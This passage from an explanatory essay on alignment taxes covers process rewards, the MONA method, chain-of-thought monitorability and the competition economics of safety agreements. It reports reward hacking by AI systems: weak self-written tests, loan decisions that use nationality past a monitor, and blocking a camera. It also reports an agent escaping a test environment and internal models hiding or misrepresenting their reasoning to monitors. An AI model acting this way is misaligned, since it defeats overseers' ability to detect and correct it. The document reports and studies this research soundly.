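In July 2026 Palandye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school word problems. One reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The other was one point for a correct final answer. They also tried weighted mixtures of the two, and had the reasoning itself checked on 45 of the questions.

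| What earned the reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Judging only the steps raised accuracy by ten points over judging only the answers, so the alignment tax on accuracy was negative. But the reasoning became less valid, contrary to the paper's abstract. The model wrote far too many steps, and some contradicted others. Giving the answer a tenth of the weight fixed most of this. The validity figures, 22% and 40%, are rough because they represent only 10 and 18 questions out of 45.

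In this comparison, grading the steps also required a full solution to every training problem, whereas the other reward required only the answer. Rewarding a model for matching a reference solution is close to imitation, and it is possible only for problems that someone has already solved. Following a known solution clearly helps a model this weak, but it might hurt a model that could find better solutions than the reference.

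### When step rewards leave the best behaviour alone

A theorem from October 2026 identifies when step rewards cost nothing in performance. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, consider an agent that has reached some point in a task with a history h of actions and results. Let A_out(h) be the set of next actions that allow the best final outcome, and let A_step(h) be the set that allows the highest total of step rewards. Whatever maximises the step rewards also achieves the best outcome if and only if, at every history,

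A_step(h) ⊆ A_out(h).

In other words, every action that the step rewards favour must also be one of the best for the outcome.

Well-meant rewards can easily break this condition. Suppose an agent can answer a question immediately or search first. A correct answer is worth 1 point, each search reduces that by 10%, and the developer adds 0.2 points per search to encourage careful work. An agent that is already sure of the answer gets 1 point for answering immediately and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 points for searching first, so the step reward makes a useless search the better choice.

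Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The developer gives every situation a progress score, rewards the agent for each increase, penalizes it for each decrease, and resets the score to zero at the end. If the agent starts with a score of 0.5, the rewards and penalties add up to −0.5 whichever route it takes. The agent gets feedback along the way, but the ranking of the routes stays the same.

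Shaping also preserves the faults of the outcome reward. If fooling the raters gets the highest score without shaping, it still does with shaping. To rule out that behaviour, an overseer has to break Wu and colleagues' condition, which will lower the measured score. The overseer can avoid this loss by favouring a behaviour that makes sense to a person, but only where several behaviours score equally well.

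### One grade for the whole task

The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, not how much data a model needs to find it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much more data a system needs when it learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and sees only their outcomes.

Ren and Xie's basic task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the learner wants to come within ε points of the best policy. If each recorded attempt has only a total score, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. If every step is scored, the known lower limit is on the order of H³/ε². Seeing only totals therefore requires about H times as many attempts, which means about 10 times as many for a ten-step task and 100 times as many for a hundred-step task. They prove that the fourth power is unavoidable even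 in a simple chain with two choices at each step and no randomness in where a choice leads, so the extra factor comes entirely from adding the scores together.

Process supervision reduces the number of attempts, but not necessarily the number of grades. If a learner that sees every step's score can reach the lower limit, it uses H³ attempts with H grades each, again H⁴ grades in total. In that case, process supervision helps most when attempts are hard to make and grades are easy to produce, as when a robot has to perform every attempt and software can score each movement.

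The difference is far larger for tasks that succeed only if every step is right. For example, a lock might have 20 switches and open only when all of them are in the correct position. A failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong. Ren and Xie's limit for such tasks doubles with every extra step, and for 20 steps it is about 260,000 recorded attempts before a learner can be sure of getting close to the best policy. If each switch were graded, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

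A model that learns by practising can do better than this, for example by starting with short tasks, so the figures do not describe how companies train reasoning models. They do show why grading steps can make training more efficient when a task is long, as Ord's point about a single mark for thousands of words also suggested. This advantage is the same whether or not an overseer understands the steps, so it does not measure how much efficiency is lost by making a system safe.

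### Approval without hindsight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a method that relies on an overseer's approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward and with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action a in situation s only with

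r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only because each step looked promising to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer does not foresee.

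The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments:

- In a programming task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned points for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy.
- In a lending task, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The invented data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the decisions came to depend on nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it.
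- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes.

MONA prevented the hack in all three. Both methods used the same rewards for individual steps, so the difference came from whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions. Process supervision combined with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gives limited protection, because a model can learn steps that look good to the grader and also set up a high score later.

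### What MONA gave up

MONA scored lower than ordinary reinforcement learning in training, but the points it lost were ones the developer had not wanted the model to earn. In the programming task, MONA's programs earned fewer points in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In the lending task, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality, while ordinary reinforcement learning did better by using it.

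The researchers designed these environments to contain a tempting hack, so the results are weak evidence of how much legitimate performance MONA would lose elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues expect a loss whenever a good plan would surprise the overseer. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The paper does not recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually still detect and correct hacks.

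The paper also proves that if the overseer's approval equals the score a particular expert would achieve by continuing after the action, a model that maximises MONA's reward does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. A perfect imitator does exactly as well as the expert. For example, suppose a task requires ten correct decisions and the expert gets each one right 90% of the time. The expert and the imitator complete the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A model trained on accurate approval chooses the right option every time, because the wrong option always has a lower expected score. However, it cannot learn from this approval to make a move that helps only when followed by actions the expert would never take.

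Real overseers have to estimate the value of an action, and their errors matter. In the grid world, adding noise to the approval made the agent less reliable. Letting the agent consider a few more future steps recovered much of the lost performance, but looking too far ahead brought the hack back.

The source of the estimates also matters. In one version of the lending task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as approval. The decisions then depended on nationality again. This is direct evidence that rewarding steps for their results differs from rewarding them because they make sense to someone, even when both methods grade every step.

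*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. In the published results, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This 88-point gap doesn't show how much realistic oversight reduces performance, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. The short training may also explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that has barely learned to push one box has little chance to cheat with two.

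A team like the one in iterated amplification could act as the overseer for tasks that no single person can judge. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such delegation, but warn that a stronger predictor might predict that a hack will score well and approve it without disclosing that it is a hack. If the team splits the work into small pieces, it may also reject good steps because it never combines the information needed to recognize their value.

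### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A developer can have a second model read the written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour instead of grading the steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines a model's monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers.

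Larger models may be harder to monitor than equally capable smaller ones. A large model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen in internal activations that the monitor does not read. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the amount of computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100. It then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and varied how long each one reasoned so that it could compare how easy equally capable models were to monitor.

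A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

The size of the tax depends on what else the developer could have done with the computation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large model uses 1 unit of computation per word and scores 70% after writing 1,000 words. A small model uses 0.1 units per word but needs 20,000 words to reach the same score. The small model therefore uses 2,000 units instead of 1,000, which is a 100% tax by Leike's measure. But if the large model could have used those 2,000 units to reach 74%, the developer has also given up four percentage points. OpenAI describes the actual loss of capability with equal computation as small, without giving a percentage, and the gain in monitorability as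 large.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the result could differ on unfamiliar work. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter if the small model has to write 20 times as much.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning did not by itself seem to make reasoning harder to monitor in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might behave differently. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains an apparent drop in monitorability late in one run, on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the cases counted by then were random variation, and a better filter left too few real ones to measure.

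### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Monitoring works only while the reasoning remains informative. Developers avoid penalising a model's written reasoning because, as Google explained in October 2026, a penalty can change the writing without changing the behaviour. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning. They say it will publish monitorability results for its new frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

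This policy conflicts with process supervision if the steps being judged are the model's written reasoning. A developer who rewards approved reasoning can no longer treat that reasoning as independent evidence of what the model is doing. When DeepSeek trained R1, its helpfulness grader read only the final response, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its safety grader read the reasoning too.

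A developer can avoid the conflict by grading only the model's actions, such as a test it writes or a depot it proposes, and not the reasoning behind them. This loses some of the benefits of process supervision, because the overseer can approve an action but can't reward the model for reaching it by sound reasoning. OpenAI still considers the trade-off worthwhile, since it already uses monitoring to catch reward hacking in its frontier models and internal agents.

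### How close are these taxes to the cost of imitation?

The monitorability tax is a poor estimate of how much performance developers would lose by making models imitate people. OpenAI's models learned from results, and readable reasoning can still contain methods that no person would have used. It can also leave out steps. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing a long multiplication may skip the fact that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that has this fact can still follow the working. Imitation is a much stronger restriction than readability, so developers who lose little performance by keeping a model's reasoning readable could still lose a lot by making it human.

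MONA comes closer, because its theory ranks the methods by score. If the approval reflects an expert's true prospects and training works perfectly, MONA scores at least as high as an imitator of that expert, and ordinary reinforcement learning scores at least as high as MONA. Imitating the expert therefore loses at least as much measured score as MONA does, relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. But the programming task shows that this loss can be misleading, because some or all of the lost points may be ones that nobody wanted the model to earn.

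The small model that learned from reference solutions was the closest to imitation in practice, and its accuracy improved. This fits the idea that imitation sacrifices little capability while a model is weaker than the people it imitates. DeepSeek was training a much stronger model and expected human patterns to hold it back, but it did not publish a version of R1-Zero restricted to those patterns. We therefore know much more about how much capability outcome training adds to such models than about how much of that gain a human-like method would have lost.

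None of these experiments measures how much splitting a task reduces a system's competitiveness, because in each one a single model works on the whole problem and the monitor can read all of its reasoning.

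## Would a shortfall push developers towards less aligned methods?

Christiano insists on competitive methods because he expects developers to abandon a safe method that falls behind. But companies pay for many things that make a product more expensive or slower to build, such as insurance and quality control, and not all of them lose customers as a result. The pressure a shortfall puts on developers depends on how strongly customers react to it and who pays when a riskier system causes an accident.

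### Two developers and one market

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers with equally capable systems split a market worth 100, so each earns 50. One switches to a safer method that makes its system 10% less capable. If customers spend in proportion to capability, that developer now earns 100 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47.4, a loss of 2.6.

Customers may react much more strongly. Suppose they pay for ten-step jobs that are worthless unless every step succeeds. If the weaker system is 10% less likely to succeed at each step, it finishes 35% as many jobs as its rival (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If customers spend in proportion to finished jobs, market shares are proportional to the tenth power of capability, and the safer developer loses 24.1 percentage points from an even split.

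Suppose the riskier method also brings a 5% chance of an accident that costs its developer 100, which is an expected cost of 5. When shares follow capability, the safer method earns more, because it avoids that cost and loses only 2.6 in sales. When shares follow the tenth power of capability, the lost sales exceed 5, so both developers choose the riskier method whatever they expect the other to do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 50 − 5 = 45, although each would have earned 50 if both had chosen the safer method.

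The result also depends on who pays for the accident.

| Who pays for the accident | Expected cost to the riskier developer | Better choice if shares follow capability | Better choice if shares follow the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer pays all 100 | 5 | Safer | Riskier |
| The two developers pay 50 each | 2.5 | Riskier, by 0.1 | Riskier |
| Its developer pays 20 and the public pays 80 | 1 | Riskier | Riskier |
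| The accident costs 500 and its developer pays it all | 25 | Safer | Safer, by 0.9 |

The developers might share the cost if an accident at one company turned customers or governments against both companies. In that case, even the market with the mild reaction becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because a company that earns 50 can't pay 500. It would go bankrupt and leave the public to bear most of the cost, and nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone.

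Optimism has a similar effect. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 5% expects to pay only 1, so it chooses the riskier method in either market.

### Developers used reinforcement learning once it worked

Developers had plenty of warning about training on results. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues warned that ratings could be manipulated. The December 2024 post against open-ended reinforcement learning appeared about three months after OpenAI released an early version of o1, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

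*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies moved from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to giving pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining about tenfold, but OpenAI quietly retired it. The move to reinforcement learning produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

Figures from Anthropic suggest how much capability a company would have given up by refusing to use reinforcement learning. Anthropic's overall capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1, although the two models predicted text almost equally well, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement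 learning.

So a company that had relied on better prediction alone would probably have fallen behind. These scores can't be used directly in the two-developer model, because a score of 149 doesn't mean 17% more capability than a score of 127. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on human ratings, so it was not a pure imitator.

This history is weaker evidence against safer methods than it first appears. No company had a finished iterated-amplification system to sell instead, so the practical choice was between reinforcement learning and slower progress. Developers were evidently unwilling to give up a large gain because of a warning. Nobody has yet offered them a method that keeps most of the gain and removes much of the risk, so we don't know how they would treat one.

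At least one company has acknowledged the competitive problem in writing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the measures that the company plans to take itself and recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A developer in the steeper of the two invented markets would say the same, since it would lose 19.1 by acting alone (24.1 in sales, less the 5 it saves on accidents) but gain 5 if its rival acted too.

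### When alignment sold the product

Competition can also spread an aligned method. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In OpenAI's 2022 comparison, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in ordinary text prediction recovered much of the loss. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service in January 2022.

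Suppose an alignment method makes customers see a system as 10% more capable. In the two-developer model, its developer's income rises from 50 to 52 if shares are proportional to capability, and to 72 if they are proportional to its tenth power. The same strong response to capability that would reduce a developer's income for using a safer but less capable method would increase it here, and the rival would have to adopt the method too.

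But customers could see the benefit of InstructGPT in every answer, whereas they can't see whether a model would sabotage a monitor or deceive its developer in a situation that hasn't come up yet. A method that prevents only rare disasters therefore appears to have drawbacks and no benefits until a disaster happens, so competition won't spread it in the same way.

InstructGPT is also an awkward example for supporters of imitation, because it replaced a model that predicted human text and became more useful partly through reinforcement learning on human ratings. Its success supports the claim that some alignment training improves a model enough to justify the effort, but that training moved the model further from pure imitation.

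Ordinary good behaviour may be somewhere in between. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, also make some of the most capable models, so good behaviour has not obviously held them back. Customers also have a reason to change supplier if their agent deletes another team's file.

### The delays that companies accept

Companies accept some alignment taxes without a commercial reward. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, a spokesperson told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

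On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six more weeks. 茄子 reports that the company will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed that regulators require 60 to 90 days.

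Developers also leave written reasoning ungraded so that monitors can learn from it, another tax that they have been willing to pay.

So companies may accept a safety measure even when it puts them at a disadvantage. But the disadvantages they have accepted are mostly short delays, which leave the training method unchanged. A six-week delay shortens a developer's lead by six weeks once, whereas a method that makes every model 10% weaker loses the developer sales for as long as it uses the method. OpenAI also paused only after something had gone wrong. In the two-developer model, an accident of that kind might lead a company to raise its estimate of the risk, which could make a safer method attractive even if its shortfall stayed the same.

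### A limit that leaves out reinforcement learning

If each developer would accept a tax as long as its rivals did too, the obvious remedy is an agreement. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed one on November 22. Developers would commit not to go past a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

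Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to support the idea. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, still describes commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. Altman and Brockman want rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But, as Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

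Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. 凤凰网科技 reports two more of his objections. A company could change its training so that its perplexity looked worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

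The last objection matters most here. Learning to predict human text is the part of current training that most resembles imitation. A cap on prediction alone would therefore restrict the part that supporters of imitation trust most, while developers could still compete on the part those supporters fear. An agreement meant to improve safety might then push developers towards less aligned methods.

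How far this would go depends on whether reinforcement learning can keep improving a model whose ability to predict text has stopped improving. Pachocki thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from prediction. If so, a limit on prediction would eventually restrain reinforcement learning too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a researcher could probably build even smarter systems despite the limit.

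They also describe an easy way to cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

Even an honest comparison of perplexity per token can mislead, because models split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in four. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicted the word no better. A crude limit on perplexity per token would therefore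 restrict Anthropic before OpenAI, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike it. Kaplan's objection may still be right, and Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway. They see the gap as a reason to add more limits, and they expect people to amend a first standard as its faults appear. Kaplan likewise wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would not favour reinforcement learning over imitation, because it would apply at the same level of capability whichever method a company used.

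An agreement may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts, because companies would continue to discover better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up with the old trend very quickly, so the reward for breaking it first would keep growing. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favour of a limit that also restricted this unused progress.

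### Laws that look at the model after training

Governments can make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, but current laws mostly concern disclosure and testing. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

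The European Union's AI Act has more force. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these laws requires developers to train by imitation or forbids them from rewarding results, but they could still affect the choice by making accidents more expensive for the company that causes them. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or no more than 0.2% of revenue for any company above the threshold. In the two-developer model, a developer with a turnover of 50 would pay 1.5 if Europe fined it 3%. Even if the fine were certain, it would be less than the 2.6 that the safer method costs in the milder market. If the developer made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing access to that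 market would cost it 10, which is enough to change its choice in the milder market but not in the steeper one.

Publicity may matter more than the fines. If incident reports lead customers to avoid a company, the company bears more of the cost of its accidents. But a developer can use a risky method and still satisfy a disclosure rule by describing the method accurately.

Testing rewards any method that produces a model that passes, so a developer gets no credit for a design that is safe by construction unless it also improves the test results. A reward-seeking model that recognises that it is being tested may pass as easily as an aligned one.

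*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens to regulation once companies move past what scaling up pretraining can provide. It expects the field to become more diffuse and complex, with new forms of competition, and recommends more transparency and oversight of whatever technical bottlenecks replace pretraining. For the choice between imitation and outcome-based training, it would be useful for companies to disclose details of the training itself, such as how much reinforcement learning they used and what they rewarded. A regulator with this information could at least check whether companies were following an agreement about methods.

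### A smaller tax is easier to agree on

A safer method can be worth having even if it carries a tax, because a low tax also makes an agreement to use it easier to keep. The next table returns to the two-developer model, with shares proportional to the tenth power of capability and an average accident loss of 5 for the riskier developer. The last column shows how much a developer would gain by secretly returning to the riskier method while its rival kept using the safer one.

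| Capability lost to the safer method | Sales lost by using it alone | Net gain from breaking an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.1 | 19.1 |
| 3% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.5 | None |

At a 1% shortfall, each developer would choose the safer method without any agreement. At 3%, they need an agreement, but a modest penalty can sustain it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be a little over 5. At 10%, it has to be more than 38, and a company that earns 50 would fight hard to avoid paying that.

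Another problem is that an agreement covering only some developers leaves the others free to gain from it. Some of the online comments that 茄子 quotes accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to freeze the race so that they don't have to compete with Google, open models or Chinese companies, but outsiders could gain whatever the two companies' motives. If three equal developers split the market and one stays outside, a 10% tax cuts each member's income from 33.3 to 20.5, while the outsider earns 58.9. With a 3% tax, each member still earns 29.8.

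This suggests a less demanding standard than Christiano's, at least in the short run. Researchers who can't eliminate a tax might still reduce it from 10% to 3%, and that could decide whether companies and governments can coordinate. But if the tax grows as systems become more powerful, an agreement that works for one generation of models may fail for the next.

### Models that companies may not release

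The model assumes that developers compete by selling their systems, but their strongest systems may never go on sale. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. She reported on November 24 that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

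The first problem in her report is that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. A second problem is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors.

Researchers and other employees told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety. These are fears about future decisions from anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than the companies' actions. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

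Keeping a model internal would remove some commercial pressure, since customers can't compare a model they can't buy. The pressure to train on results would remain, because a company can use an internal model to speed up its own research, and a stronger one still helps it stay ahead. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Could a safer method make things worse?

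The argument so far assumes that more use of the safer method is good, which Wei Dai questioned in *Prize for probable problems*. If researchers can't prove that iterated amplification stays aligned as the rounds continue, it might be risky yet extremely tempting to deploy. The world could then be worse off than if developers could build only obviously dangerous systems, such as powerful reinforcement learners, because people might avoid those.

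He wondered whether anyone could express the worry mathematically. A simple version multiplies the chance that someone deploys a system by the chance that the system then causes a disaster.

| Method | Chance of deployment | Chance of disaster if deployed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously dangerous | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Somewhat safer | 60% | 5% | 3% |

In this invented case, the safer method is a quarter as risky if deployed, but it makes deployment six times as likely, so the total risk rises. The total would fall only if the chance of deployment stayed below 40%.

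Wei Dai considered the objection that his argument applies to all work on AI safety. He thought it applied especially to iterated amplification, because the method looks plausibly safe even if nobody has solved its deeper problems, whereas some other approaches are obviously unsafe or impossible to build without a strong theory. Policymakers trying to win a war or avoid economic defeat might dismiss the remaining problems of iterated amplification as esoteric.

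Events since 2018 have weakened the worry for ordinary products. The worry depends on developers holding back from the more dangerous method, and they have not held back from reinforcement learning. If the chance of deployment is already close to 100%, a safer substitute can hardly raise it, so reducing the chance of disaster from 20% to 5% has almost no downside.

The worry is more relevant to the models Mills describes, because the companies have not decided whether to release them or whether to train their successors. A method that fixed the visible problems but left the hidden ones could lead the companies to go ahead.
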